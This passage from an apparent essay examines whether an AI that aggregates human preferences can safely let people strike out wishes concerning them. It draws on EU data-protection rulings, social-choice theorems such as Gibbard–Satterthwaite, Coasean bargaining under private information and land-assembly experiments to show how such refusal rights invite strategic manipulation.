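Cederborg usually speaks of preferences that "refer to" a person, which suggests looking at the content of the preference. The wording alone is an unreliable guide because it is too easy to change. Bob, for instance, could say that he has no wishes about heretics and only wants the AI to be ethical. Cederborg used wishes like Bob's to show why an AI cannot protect people merely by filtering out hostile preferences, but they are also a problem for a rule that depends on what a preference is about. A better test is whether changing only the person's situation could satisfy or frustrate the wish. Bo's wish for quiet counts as a wish about noise, because drumming behind a perfect soundproof wall would not frustrate it. Bob's wish is about the heretics, because he considers an AI that leaves them in peace unethical.

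Even this version gives odd results in two kinds of case. A burglar could strike out his victim's wish to see him in prison, because the wish is about him and she doesn't hold it for his benefit. She could restate it as a wish to be safe at home, which is the move Bo makes with the drums, though here most people would be glad it works. The test also doesn't protect someone from people who merely find him in the way. If Ann wants a swimming pool where Steve's house stands, her wish is about a piece of land. An AI that adopts it may knock down Steve's house without aiming to hurt him. This is one reason Cederborg's safeguard is not sufficient on its own.

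A causal test would close that gap by counting any preference as about Steve if acting on it would affect him. It would cover the swimming pool, but also the road, the price of bread and nearly everything else a very powerful AI might do. In the drums example, Steve could strike out Bo's wish for quiet and Bo could strike out Steve's wish to play, so the default would decide whether there is any drumming. Under this test, a right over which preferences are adopted becomes a right over outcomes, with the same tendency to block everything.

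### The exam script

European courts have faced a similar question in data law. A person's rights to see, correct or erase data cover "any information relating to" her, so judges have had to decide when information relates to someone. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam in 2009 and later asked his professional institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that the script was not personal data. The case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in Nowak's favour.

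According to the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to him. Nowak's exam answers met all three criteria. They showed what he knew, the institute had collected them to judge whether he was fit for the profession, and the result could affect his chances of entering it. The court found that the examiner's comments also relate to Nowak. They relate to the examiner too, but SCL's *CJEU*, a note for technology lawyers, quotes the court's view that this does not weaken the candidate's claim.

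Any one of the three links is enough, so data can relate to a person merely by affecting them. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued in *The law of everything* (2018) that nearly all data will therefore qualify as personal. Her example was weather readings from a nightlife street in Eindhoven, which a project combined with other data to predict and influence visitors' behavior. She expected the law's demanding duties to become impossible to maintain once they applied to everything. With an approval right, the same test would do worse than create a heavy workload, because Steve could strike out Ann's wish for a road on the ground that it affects him.

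The same court had earlier taken a narrower view. An applicant had asked to see the legal analysis behind an official decision on her case. Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data* explains that the judges held that her name, date of birth and nationality were personal data but the analysis was not, since it concerned how the authority applied the law. The analysis presumably mattered to her at least as much as the examiner's comments mattered to Nowak, but the judges based their decision on the purpose of data protection. An approval right would need a similar limit. Its purpose in Cederborg's work is to keep an AI from wanting to harm someone, which suggests a fairly narrow reading.

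A preference about Steve always belongs to somebody else as well. In a 2025 case about comments that an EU banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte, the CJEU held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* says this clarifies the Nowak test, in that an opinion relates to its author without any inquiry into content, purpose or effect. Bo's wish that Steve stop drumming would therefore be Bo's data and, by its content, Steve's too. Data law can often accommodate such overlaps, since an examiner and a candidate can each have a copy of the same comment. But the AI either counts Bo's wish or doesn't, so Bo and Steve can't share it in this way.

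The four tests disagree about when a person may strike out somebody else's wish:

| Test | Ann's wish for a road past Steve's house | Bo's wish for quiet | A victim's wish to see her burglar in prison | Other people's wish to change Dave's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's self-regarding conduct | No | No | No | Yes |
| Content of the preference | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
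| Content, purpose or effect, as in data law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mill's test probably comes closest to what most people would want in these cases, while the content test is closest to Cederborg's rule. Both leave room for argument about borderline cases, so it matters who applies them. If Steve decides what concerns him, he can claim that the road does. If Bo decides what his own wish is about, Steve's right protects him only from neighbours who word their wishes carelessly. If everyone votes, a majority can declare Dave's knuckles a public matter. The alternatives are to fix a list of protected matters in advance or to have an independent party decide each dispute, but people could still try to influence the list or the judge.

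### When everyone agrees on the boundary

Suppose everyone knew which events affected Steve alone. *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) examines whether society could then leave such events out of its decisions. It starts from a principle inspired by Mill. Suppose society ranks plan A above plan B, and then something happens to Steve that makes him worse off under both plans, or better off under both. If nobody else is affected and Steve still prefers A, society should not switch to B, because that would penalize him for something that is nobody else's business.

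This sounds undemanding, but familiar ways of weighing people's interests violate it. Take a rule that adds up everyone's welfare:

| | Steve under A | Ann under A | Steve under B | Ann under B | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 against 8 | A |
| After Steve's private loss | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 against 7 | B |

Steve still prefers A, and nothing has changed for Ann, but A is no longer chosen. A rule that favours whoever is worst off avoids this problem when a person's welfare falls, but has it when their welfare rises. Suppose Steve and Ann have welfare levels of 2 and 5 under A, and 1 and 8 under B. The rule chooses A, because the worst-off person does better under it. If Steve takes up a hobby that adds 8 to his welfare under either plan, the figures become 10 and 5 under A, and 9 and 8 under B, so the rule switches to B even though Steve still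 prefers A.

Mariotti and Veneziani proved that no adjustment of the weights will help. If a rule ranks all outcomes consistently, agrees with people whenever they are unanimous and obeys the full principle, it must be dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences always prevail. Restricted versions of the principle are compatible with standard rules. For example, the worst-off rule satisfies a version that covers only losses. Mariotti and Veneziani returned to the result in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2017) and treated it as a problem for liberal political philosophy in general.

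The theorem is about ranking levels of welfare, while an approval right governs which preferences an AI adopts, so the theorem doesn't show that such a right is impossible. But the AI still has to weigh the preferences that remain, and if the weight of Steve's interests depends on how his private life goes, his private life can change the decision about the road. Ann then has a stake in it, even if she has no feelings about it, so she can argue that it concerns her too.

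## When does it pay to lie about preferences or approvals?

Suppose an impartial judge settled every dispute over what concerns Steve, so that nobody could gain from a scope claim. Steve could still misstate what he wants. He could also refuse to let other people's preferences count because they block something he wants, even if he doesn't object to them. The first kind of lie is much older than approval rights. Voters misstate their preferences when they abandon a hopeless favourite for a rival with a chance, and a theorem from the 1970s shows that hardly any decision rule can remove the incentive to do so.

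### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the theorem in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. It covers rules that ask each person to rank the options and then pick one winner without using chance. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, states two conditions for such a rule:

1. *Unanimity.* If everyone ranks the same option first, the rule picks it.
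2. *Strategy-proofness.* Nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking.

If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, every rule that meets both conditions is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person's first choice always wins. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) gives a version of this result that does not require unanimity. Any such rule either can be manipulated, guarantees one person her favourite among the possible outcomes, or never produces more than two outcomes.

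Demuynck follows a proof by Arunava Sen (not Amartya Sen, whose theorem about rights came earlier), which starts with two people. Steve and Bo share a fence and must paint it red, green or blue. Steve likes red best, then green, then blue, and Bo's order is the reverse. Suppose the rule picks green. If Steve falsely moves green to the bottom of his list, both lists rank blue above green. Green then can't win, because a rule that meets the two conditions never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. Red can't win either, since Steve would then have gained by lying, so blue must win. By the same reasoning, if only Bo moves green to the bottom, red must win.

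Now suppose both men rank green last. Blue must win, because otherwise Bo, if he really had this ranking, could get blue, his favourite, by moving green back up. But red must win too, because otherwise Steve could get red, his favourite, in the same way. Blue and red can't both win, so the rule could not have picked the compromise and must always give one of the two men his favourite.

The winner must also always be the same man's first choice. Suppose red wins when Steve puts red first and Bo puts blue first. The lower places on their lists turn out not to matter. If Steve puts green first instead, green must win. Otherwise blue would win, and if Steve's true order were green, red, blue, he could get red by pretending to like it best. If Steve puts red first and Bo puts green first, red must still win. Otherwise green would win, and if Bo's true order were blue, green, red, he could get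 green instead of red by pretending to like green best. Repeating these steps covers every combination, so Steve is a dictator. For larger groups, Demuynck treats two of the people as one person who casts two identical ballots, which reduces a problem about n people to one about n − 1.

The theorem applies both to elections and to an AI that picks a plan from people's stated rankings. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't help, because someone to whom a road is worth −4 can say −40. However, the theorem shows only that somebody can gain by lying in some situation. As Arribillaga and Massó (2017) note in *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability*, there may be one such situation or many. The liar also has to guess what the others will say. In a vote among billions, a single false ranking will almost never change the result. Decisions about one person's life usually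 interest only a few people, so a lie is much more likely to matter there.

### Ways around the theorem

Relaxing any of the theorem's conditions may avoid its conclusion. With two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. With more options, it may help to know something about people's preferences. Taking the middle number worked for the flatmates' thermostat because each of them liked a temperature less the further it was from her favourite. Colours of paint have no such order. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2024) extend the impossibility to a broader set of cases in *The structure of strategy-proof rules*, showing that not every restriction on preferences helps.

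Payments can also remove the incentive to lie. The economist Theodore Groves devised a scheme that makes it worthwhile for people to report their preferences about public decisions truthfully, provided that they value money and the decision separately. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that, for a wide range of possible preferences, no other payment scheme does this.

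If a group draws one ballot at random and follows it, nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. Voters also have no reason to lie if the group draws two options at random and then holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof lottery based on rankings without ties is a mixture of schemes in which either only one voter can affect the outcome or only two fixed outcomes are possible. If there are at least three options and the lottery must never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, the only strategy-proof lotteries are mixtures of dictatorships.

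Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. In the fence example, suppose Steve values red at 1, green at 0.9 and blue at 0, while Bo values blue at 1, green at 0.9 and red at 0. Drawing a ballot gives each man an expected value of 0.5, but choosing green for certain would give each 0.9. He also proved that a strategy-proof lottery that never misses such gains must be a plain dictatorship.

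PCEV's delegates also start bargaining from an imaginary lottery in which a ballot is drawn from a hat. This lottery is strategy-proof only if nobody bargains over it. Hateful people get better deals under PCEV, so a version that relied on what people said they wanted would give harmless people a reason to pretend to be hateful. MPCEV removes that reason where the victims can refuse the hateful wish, but they can also use their power to refuse to manipulate the outcome.

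### Refusing a preference to win a room

Steve and Bo each want the only spare room in a shared house, with a strength of 2. Ann wants Steve to have it, with a strength of 1, and Cy wants Bo to have it, with a strength of 2. An AI that adds up these preferences gives the room to Bo, by 4 to 3.

Cy's wish is partly about Steve, since Cy wants Steve not to get the room. Suppose Steve may therefore refuse to let it count. If he does, he wins 3 to 2. But Ann's wish is about Bo in the same way, and if Bo also refuses to let hers count, the two men tie.

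| | Bo lets Ann's preference count | Bo refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Steve lets Cy's preference count | Bo wins 4 to 3 | Bo wins 4 to 2 |
| Steve refuses it | Steve wins 3 to 2 | Tie, 2 to 2 |

Refusing never makes either man worse off, whatever the other does, and it sometimes gets him the room or an even chance of it. So both will refuse, and the AI will have to toss a coin, which leaves Ann and Cy with no influence. The loss would be greater if Cy were replaced by a hundred people who know that Bo works nights and needs a quiet place to sleep, because Steve could strike out all their preferences in the same way.

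If the AI could read the strength of everyone's preferences perfectly, Steve could no longer claim that the room is worth 5 to him, but he could still refuse Cy's preference. An approval right therefore adds a second way to manipulate the result. If the AI has to rely on what people say, each kind of manipulation also makes the other more useful. Once both men have refused, only their own two claims are left, and either man can break the tie by saying 3 instead of 2.

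The second kind of manipulation also works in votes between only two outcomes, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover. Suppose five housemates vote on whether Steve or Bo gets the room. Steve and Ann vote for Steve, while Bo, Cy and Di vote for Bo. With two outcomes, nobody can gain by voting against his own wishes. But if Steve may refuse Cy's and Di's votes on the ground that they are about him, he wins by 2 to 1.

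Whether Steve has lied depends on what approving means. If it means "I don't mind Cy having a say about me", a refusal made purely to win is false. If it means "on balance, I want the AI to count this", his refusal is truthful, because he doesn't want that. On the second meaning, perfect honesty would not prevent such refusals. MPCEV depends on whether Steve would approve of its counting a preference, and an AI that knew his mind completely might correctly predict that he would refuse any preference that kept him from getting the room. The rule needs to specify which meaning it uses, and a designer who chooses the first then has to find out Steve's reasons for refusing.

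### Making someone waive a right

Steve's refusal helps him, but a refusal can also backfire, as when Prude declines to read the book and so lets Lewd read it. Under Gibbard's rule, a right lapses when using it would backfire like this. The rule works well when people report honestly, but other people's false reports can also make a person's right lapse.

Karni shows this with Gibbard's example of Edwin, Angelina and a judge. Either Edwin and Angelina both stay single, they marry each other, or Angelina marries the judge.

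| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin | Both stay single | They marry | Angelina marries the judge |
| Angelina | They marry | Both stay single | Angelina marries the judge |

Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina. She has a right to marry the judge rather than accept either of the other outcomes, and the judge will do whatever she wants. If both are honest, she has no wish to use her right, Edwin uses his, and they stay single. Angelina can submit six different rankings, and against an honest Edwin they have these results:

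| What Angelina reports, from best to worst | Result |
|---|---|
| Marry Edwin, stay single, marry the judge (the truth) | Both stay single |
| Stay single, marry Edwin, marry the judge | Both stay single |
| Stay single, marry the judge, marry Edwin | Both stay single |
| Marry Edwin, marry the judge, stay single | They marry |
| Marry the judge, marry Edwin, stay single | Angelina marries the judge |
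| Marry the judge, stay single, marry Edwin | Angelina marries the judge |

Angelina can get what she wants by falsely claiming that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. Edwin's use of his right then appears to lead her to marry the judge. That is the outcome he likes least, so the rule waives his right for him, and he and Angelina marry. Edwin has six possible reports, and whatever Angelina reports, none gives him a better outcome than the truth. A pair of reports is an *equilibrium* if neither person can gain by changing only his or her own. Edwin's honest report and Angelina's lie form an equilibrium, but two honest reports do not.

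Edwin can lie in return, but this helps only if she hears his lie first. He can claim that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. His right then no longer lapses, and if she lies, she marries the judge. If she believes that he will stick to his lie, she does better to tell the truth, and both stay single. If both stick to their lies, she marries the judge, which is the worst outcome for each of them. Karni remarks that the result depends on their personalities, what they know and how they negotiate. Whether the result is just depends on one's view of threats and cheating.

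In *Game-Theoretic Remarks on Gibbard's Libertarian Social Choice Functions*, Gardner (1980) argued that exactly one of the rules satisfying Gibbard's libertarian claim deserves a libertarian's approval. In other work that year, he treated the choice of what to report as a game and called a rule strategically consistent if the game's equilibrium gives the same outcome as honest reports. He concluded that a liberal rule fails this test, whether people act alone or can cooperate, if it satisfies Gibbard's condition and strong Pareto optimality, which rules out any outcome that could be changed to benefit someone without harming anyone else. For example, when Edwin and Angelina each act alone, honest reports would leave them single, but they marry in the equilibrium where Edwin reports honestly.

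Angelina might not even need to lie. Suppose she really would rather marry the judge than stay single. Without the judge, Edwin's right would stand and both would stay single. If a willing judge is available, Edwin's right lapses and Edwin marries Angelina, although nobody marries the judge. Karni proved more generally that adding an option can change the outcome of Gibbard's rule even if the new option is not chosen. People can therefore manipulate the rule by finding new options as well as by lying about existing ones.

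An AI that inferred approvals from people's interests would have the same weakness. Suppose it assumed that Steve approves of counting Cy's preference whenever everyone's reports imply that refusing would leave Steve worse off. His housemates could then submit false reports that lead the AI to infer an approval Steve never gave.

### When people can make deals

Breyer and Gardner (1980) found in *Liberal paradox, game equilibrium, and Gibbard optimum* that voluntary cooperation doesn't solve the problem in general. Still, Edwin and Angelina might avoid the worst outcome by talking to each other, and Prude and Lewd could sign an agreement about the book.

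Their test uses the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting together. The core can be empty. If three people divide a cake by majority vote, any two can agree to shut out the third, but the third can then offer one of them a slightly larger slice, so some pair always has a reason to break the agreement. Breyer and Gardner found that the core can also be empty when each member of a group controls one issue of their own, so freedom to cooperate does not guarantee a stable agreement.

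They also found a condition that rules out this problem. If at least n − 1 of the n people care more about their own issue than about all the other issues together, the core is not empty, and people acting separately reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The second result is fairly simple to explain when a person's preferences about different issues are additive. We can start from the outcome in which everyone settles her own issue as she likes and change some of the decisions. If the change affects the issue of one of these n − 1 people, she loses more on it than she can gain on the others. If it affects only the remaining person's issue, she loses too, because no other decision has changed to compensate her.

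This condition is hard to meet in large groups. For example, 100 people might live on a street, each with a hobby worth 10 to its owner and −1 to each of the other 99. If everyone pursues their hobby, each person gets 10 − 99 = −89, so they would all be better off without any hobbies. To meet Breyer and Gardner's condition, at least 99 of them would have to value their own hobby at more than 99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so residents who fail to meet it may still reach a workable agreement.

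### When honesty is safe

In some cases people can decide their own affairs without any reason to lie. Mia and Noor each choose a shirt. Suppose Mia prefers white for herself whatever Noor wears, and Noor prefers blue whatever Mia wears. Preferences like these are *separable*: what a person wants on one matter doesn't depend on how other matters turn out. For choices about which items to include in a set, Arribillaga and Massó write the condition as

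A ∪ {x} is better than A if and only if {x} is better than nothing,

for every set A that does not already contain x. If Mia would like blue on Noor when it is the only blue shirt in the room, she must also like it when other people are wearing blue.

With separable preferences, letting each person decide her own matter is strategy-proof. Mia's report affects only her own shirt, and she prefers white whatever the others wear, so a false report can only get her a colour she likes less. She may hate seeing Noor in blue, but lying about her own preference does not change what Noor wears. Nosy preferences therefore give nobody a reason to lie in this setting, though they can still cause waste, as in Gibbard's second paradox.

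In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) study rules for choosing a subset from a list of objects. For each object, a committee rule specifies which groups of voters have enough support to include it, and adding supporters never hurts the object's chances. They proved that these are the only rules that are strategy-proof for separable preferences and can produce any subset. Individual rights are one example. If the object is "Mia wears blue", the groups with enough support are those that include Mia. Two other examples are a majority vote of the whole town on Mia's shirt and a rule that puts her in blue only if everyone agrees. Since these rules are also strategy-proof, preventing lies is not enough to justify letting Mia choose.

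*Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (Le Breton and Sen, 1999) extended the result to matters with more than two possibilities, such as a shirt that comes in ten colours. If people may have a rich enough variety of separable preferences, every strategy-proof rule must settle each matter using only people's preferences about that matter. The paper also identified the libertarian rule within this framework and showed the limits of the framework. The weakest workable condition is roughly that a person always prefers each matter to be settled as it is in her favourite outcome, however the other matters are settled. If people may have every preference that meets this condition and even one that doesn't, only dictatorships are strategy-proof.

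When preferences are conditional, a person can gain by lying under this rule. Suppose Mia again wants to match Noor, while Noor wants to look different. Each names her favourite combination and wears her own part of it. Mia names both in white. Noor names Mia in white and herself in blue, so they don't match. Mia would have done better to say "both in blue". But then Noor would have done better to ask for white for herself, and so on without end.

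Such preferences are also common in shared decisions. Arribillaga and Massó describe a university department hiring several new professors. A voter likes candidates x and y best, but they work in similar areas, so if x is hired, she would rather add only z, who works on something else, than both y and z. Whether she should vote for y therefore depends on whether x will be hired. *A maximal domain for strategy-proof and no-vetoer rules in the multi-object choice* (2014) shows that here too, a rule that must work for all separable preferences and any further kind cannot be strategy-proof without giving somebody a veto.

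Vetoes can reduce the scope for lying in such votes. Arribillaga and Massó compared rules that hire a candidate once she has a fixed number of votes, when voters may have any preferences. Manipulation is least possible when each candidate needs either one vote or everybody's. If one vote is enough, everyone on an honest voter's list is hired, so she can regret only the additions. Under unanimity she can regret only the omissions, since her vote is enough to block anyone outside her list. With any quota in between, she can regret both. This is a point in favour of requiring everyone's approval, although such a rule will often hire nobody.

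Honesty also breaks down when a rule tries to recover the waste that nosy preferences cause. Take Erin's humming and Dave's knuckle-cracking again. Suppose an AI lets each of them decide about their own habit unless both would prefer to see both habits stop, in which case it stops both. Humming is worth 2 to Erin, and cracking would cost her 3. Humming costs Dave 3. But this time Dave has gone off cracking his knuckles and would rather not do it. If he says so, he stops and Erin goes on humming. If he instead claims that cracking is worth 1 to him, the AI calculates as follows:

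| | Dave, as he reports it | Erin |
|---|---|---|
| Both habits continue | 1 − 3 = −2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both habits stop | 0 | 0 |

The AI stops both habits. Dave has given up something he did not want in exchange for Erin's silence, and she has lost 2. A cleverer deal-making rule wouldn't solve this in general. The theorem of Barberà and colleagues implies that a rule that can produce every combination of habits and leaves nobody a reason to lie must decide each habit separately, so it cannot trade one for another. Conditional approval does allow such trades, which let an honest Dave and Erin get rid of both habits but also give people a reason to invent habits they can offer to give up.

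The positive result applies to an approval right only when a refusal affects nothing except the refuser's own life. If Dave refuses everyone's wish to change him, he stays as he is, and his refusal decides nothing about anyone else's life. But when Steve refuses Cy's preference, he also decides whether Bo gets a room. A designer could let Steve's refusal remove a preference from decisions about his own life but not from decisions about shared things. Cy's preference would then count when the AI allocates the room, and Steve would gain nothing by refusing it. This would protect Steve less against people who wish him harm, because they could pursue him through shared things, for instance by asking for a swimming pool where his house stands.

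## Why can a right of refusal stop a decision that would leave everyone better off?

To protect Steve's house from Ann's swimming pool, a designer would have to let him refuse some things that other people want. Ann can still get her pool if she gains more from it than Steve loses, because she can pay him enough to agree and still come out ahead. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument about pollution and similar harms. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, summarizes his claim that if bargaining costs next to nothing, the people involved will arrange payments that lead to the efficient outcome. That is the outcome with the largest total gain after subtracting the losses.

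Suppose a factory is worth 60 to its owner, and its smoke costs Steve 40. If Steve has a right to clean air, the owner can pay him 50 to accept the smoke, and both are better off. If the owner has a right to pollute, Steve would pay at most 40 to stop him, which is less than the factory is worth to the owner, so it opens. Coase argued that the right determines whether the owner has to pay Steve but doesn't affect whether the factory opens.

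The argument runs into trouble when only Steve knows his loss. Suppose the owner knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. If he makes a single offer of p, Steve accepts with probability p/100, so the owner's expected profit is

(p/100) × (60 − p),

which is largest when p = 30. Steve then accepts 30% of the time, although the factory would be worth opening 60% of the time. Half of the worthwhile deals fail, and nobody has lied or held out. If the owner is known to raise his offer after a refusal, Steve also has a reason to turn down 30 when his loss is only 10.

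### A hundred residents

The problem is much worse in a large group. Suppose the smoke affects a hundred residents, each of whom can refuse to let the factory open. Each resident's loss is known only to her, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and is independent of the others' losses. The factory is again worth 60. The losses total about 50, and the chance that they exceed 60 is less than one in a thousand, so the factory is almost certainly worth opening. If the owner knew each resident's loss, he could pay her that amount plus 0.05, or about 55 in all, and everyone would gain.

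Since he can't, he asks the residents to report their losses. He promises to pay each of them what she reports and to open the factory if the total is at most 60. Rosa's loss is 0.5. If the other 99 are honest, their losses total about 49.5. Claiming 1 instead of 0.5 doubles her payment, and it stops the factory only if the others' total falls between 59 and 59.5, which happens about once in 5,000 times. An honest report would only cover her loss, so she has nothing to lose by claiming 1. The others can reason in the same way. If everybody claims 1, the total is 100 and the factory stays shut. No resident can change that by being honest, because the total would still be at least 99.

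A cleverer payment scheme doesn't help much. Let Q(v) be the probability that the factory opens if a resident reports a loss of v, and let T(v) be the payment she can expect. Someone whose loss is 1 agrees to take part only if T(1) is at least Q(1). Someone with a smaller loss v could pretend that it was 1, so honesty must be at least as good for her:

T(v) − vQ(v) ≥ T(1) − vQ(1) ≥ (1 − v)Q(1).

In a large group one report hardly affects the decision, so Q(v) and Q(1) are both close to some number Q. By the inequality, T(v) must then be at least about Q. This means every resident must expect to be paid nearly 1 whenever the factory opens, even if the smoke hardly bothers her. The payments total nearly 100 for a factory worth 60, so the owner can break even only if Q is close to zero.

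The exact calculation for these figures counts every loss twice. An owner who offers everyone the same price p gets the consent of a fraction p of the residents and pays an average of p × p per resident. To get slightly more consent, he must also pay more to those who would have accepted less, so each extra consent costs him 2p. With a hundred residents, the factory can therefore open only when the true losses total about 30 or less, which almost never happens. The table gives the highest probability that any scheme can achieve if residents have no reason to lie, none of them expects to lose by taking part, and the owner at least breaks even on average.

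| Residents | Value of the factory | Chance that it is worth opening | Highest possible chance that it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 68% | About 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 86% | About 3% |
| 100 | 60 | Over 99.9% | Less than one in a hundred billion |

With one resident, the owner can reach 60% by offering the factory's full value, but he then makes no profit. As the group grows, the factory becomes less likely to open even though it is more likely to be worth opening.

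### The general result

*Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) analyses the case in which a firm must compensate every resident. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains Rob's result by noting that, as the number of residents grows, they overstate their losses so much that the firm cannot pay them all and still make a profit. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that, under very mild conditions, when a yes-or-no decision requires everyone's agreement, the probability that an efficient proposal is accepted falls to zero as the number of people grows. It also gives an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that the proposal is efficient.

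Giving the right to the firm doesn't solve the problem, because the residents must then raise money to pay the firm to pollute less, and each has a reason to understate her loss and leave the others to pay. Neeman points out that when there are enough residents, they all do this and the pollution continues. In a large group, then, the outcome depends largely on who holds the right at first, which is the opposite of what Coase's argument implies. Neeman's remedy is to divide the right between the firm and the residents.

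Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists four conditions behind the results of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite:

1. Each person's value is private and independent of everyone else's.
2. Nobody has to contribute against her will.
3. The payments must balance.
4. Nobody can be shut out of the result.

Relaxing one of the last three can rescue the decision, but doing so usually has a drawback. If a majority can impose the decision, it can go ahead, but Dearden notes that the minority may suffer an extreme loss. If an outsider covers the deficit, the hundred residents can each receive 1, but the outsider has to pay the missing 40. Excluding people works better where it is possible, but smoke reaches everyone. Dearden's example is a professional group that wants to hire an expensive speaker and can turn away members who won't pay. A member who understates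 her interest may be excluded from the talk, and as the group grows, an auction-like procedure comes close to full efficiency.

The first condition makes the failure look especially wasteful. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, observes that when values are independent, a large group's average value is so predictable that the group loses little by deciding without asking anyone. In the example, an official who knew only the range of losses could order the factory to open and would be right more than 999 times in 1,000. The group could decide well without the residents' private information, but it needs their consent, and they can use that information to raise the price of consenting.

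A later paper, *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), finds a similar failure in a different way. It studies a rule, which it calls "properly robust", for providing a public good such as a park. Even when enough people value the good highly to make it worthwhile, the probability that this rule provides it approaches zero as the group grows, unless almost everyone values it highly.

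### When one person's loss is evidence about another's

Pesendorfer dropped the assumption of independence. His example is plants that emit chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Once scientists had discovered the damage, people's opinions of such plants were likely to change in the same direction. A mediator who has heard from 99 residents therefore knows something about the hundredth resident's opinion, which weakens that resident's bargaining position.

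In the simplest version of Pesendorfer's model, each resident loses either 1 or nothing. Suppose the chance of a loss is the same for every resident but unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A resident who suffers a loss then has reason to think that many others do too. Pesendorfer's cheapest scheme pays people who report a loss only if everybody reports one. In a group of a hundred, someone with a real loss puts the chance of this at about 1 in 50, while someone without a loss puts it at 1 in 5,050. The promised payment is therefore worth a hundred times as much to an honest claimant as to a liar. This ratio grows with the size of the group, so a promise large enough to satisfy people with a real loss soon stops tempting others to lie.

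Pesendorfer proved that if the group is large enough, such schemes can open the factory exactly when it is worth opening. The proof requires that residents never have to pay, that the budget balances on average, and that for every possible size of loss, all residents could suffer it at once. If the budget must balance every time, the factory still opens with positive probability in large groups.

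The payments are so large that the scheme is hard to take literally. Suppose the factory is worth 60 and opens if at most 60 of the hundred residents would suffer. Each person with a loss then needs a promise of about 18, payable only if all hundred report a loss. The total would be about 1,830, more than thirty times the value of the factory, and it would be due only if the factory stayed shut. Residents accept this gamble because it is fair on average, but few people would call it compensation, since those who suffer from the smoke when the factory opens get nothing.

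Other economists doubt that a mediator could know enough to use such correlations. Neeman (2004) shows that schemes that remove all the advantage of private information depend on the hidden assumption that a person's beliefs about others reveal her own preferences. Two residents may well hold the same beliefs about their neighbours and yet dislike smoke to different degrees. Hellwig remarks that such schemes tend to be highly sensitive to the exact probabilities assumed.

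*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) considers groups in which people's preferences are closely related to those of their neighbours but almost unrelated to those of people further away. The bargaining procedure must also be anonymous, meaning that it depends on how many people report each preference and not on who they are. Under these conditions, the outcome of bargaining in a large group does not depend on what people want, and either almost nothing changes or the change violates somebody's rights.

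Preferences about a person seem closer to this second model than to Pesendorfer's. Everyone in Erin's flat might suffer from her humming for the same reason, that she is loud. But an approval right protects what Erin wants for herself, and we can infer very little from her fondness for humming about whether Dave would give up cracking his knuckles. When such wishes are correlated, it is often within a family or a congregation, which is the local correlation that Lehrer and Neeman describe. A shared danger to health, for example, could produce broader correlation. Correlation is therefore least likely to help with the most personal matters, which an approval right is chiefly meant to protect.

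### Buyers and sellers in the laboratory

Experimental economists have studied holdouts mainly through land assembly, in which a developer needs several neighbouring plots and each owner can block the project. Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, recruited 150 students to play three versions of a land-assembly game. In the basic version, one buyer faced two sellers, and each player knew only their own valuation. Either plot alone was worthless to the buyer, who paid nothing unless both sellers agreed. The buyer could make offers in up to five periods, and each delay reduced everyone's earnings by 5%.

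The groups played 45 rounds of this version. The deal was worth making in 32 of them, and the buyer got both plots in 23 of those 32, so 28% of the worthwhile deals failed. Sellers turned down an offer above their valuation in 22.6% of cases. However, 60% of the buyers' final offers were lower than the offer that would have maximized their expected profit. In four of the nine failures, no seller had held out. Winn and McCarter conclude that buyers "hold out" more often than sellers do.

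Failures were more common in a game with four sellers. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, studied 210 students, 75 of them in the basic version. The sellers could message one another, and the buyer had to complete any purchase already agreed, even if another seller refused. Half of the 24 worthwhile projects failed, and 48.3% of the sellers rejected an offer that exceeded the value of their property after tax.

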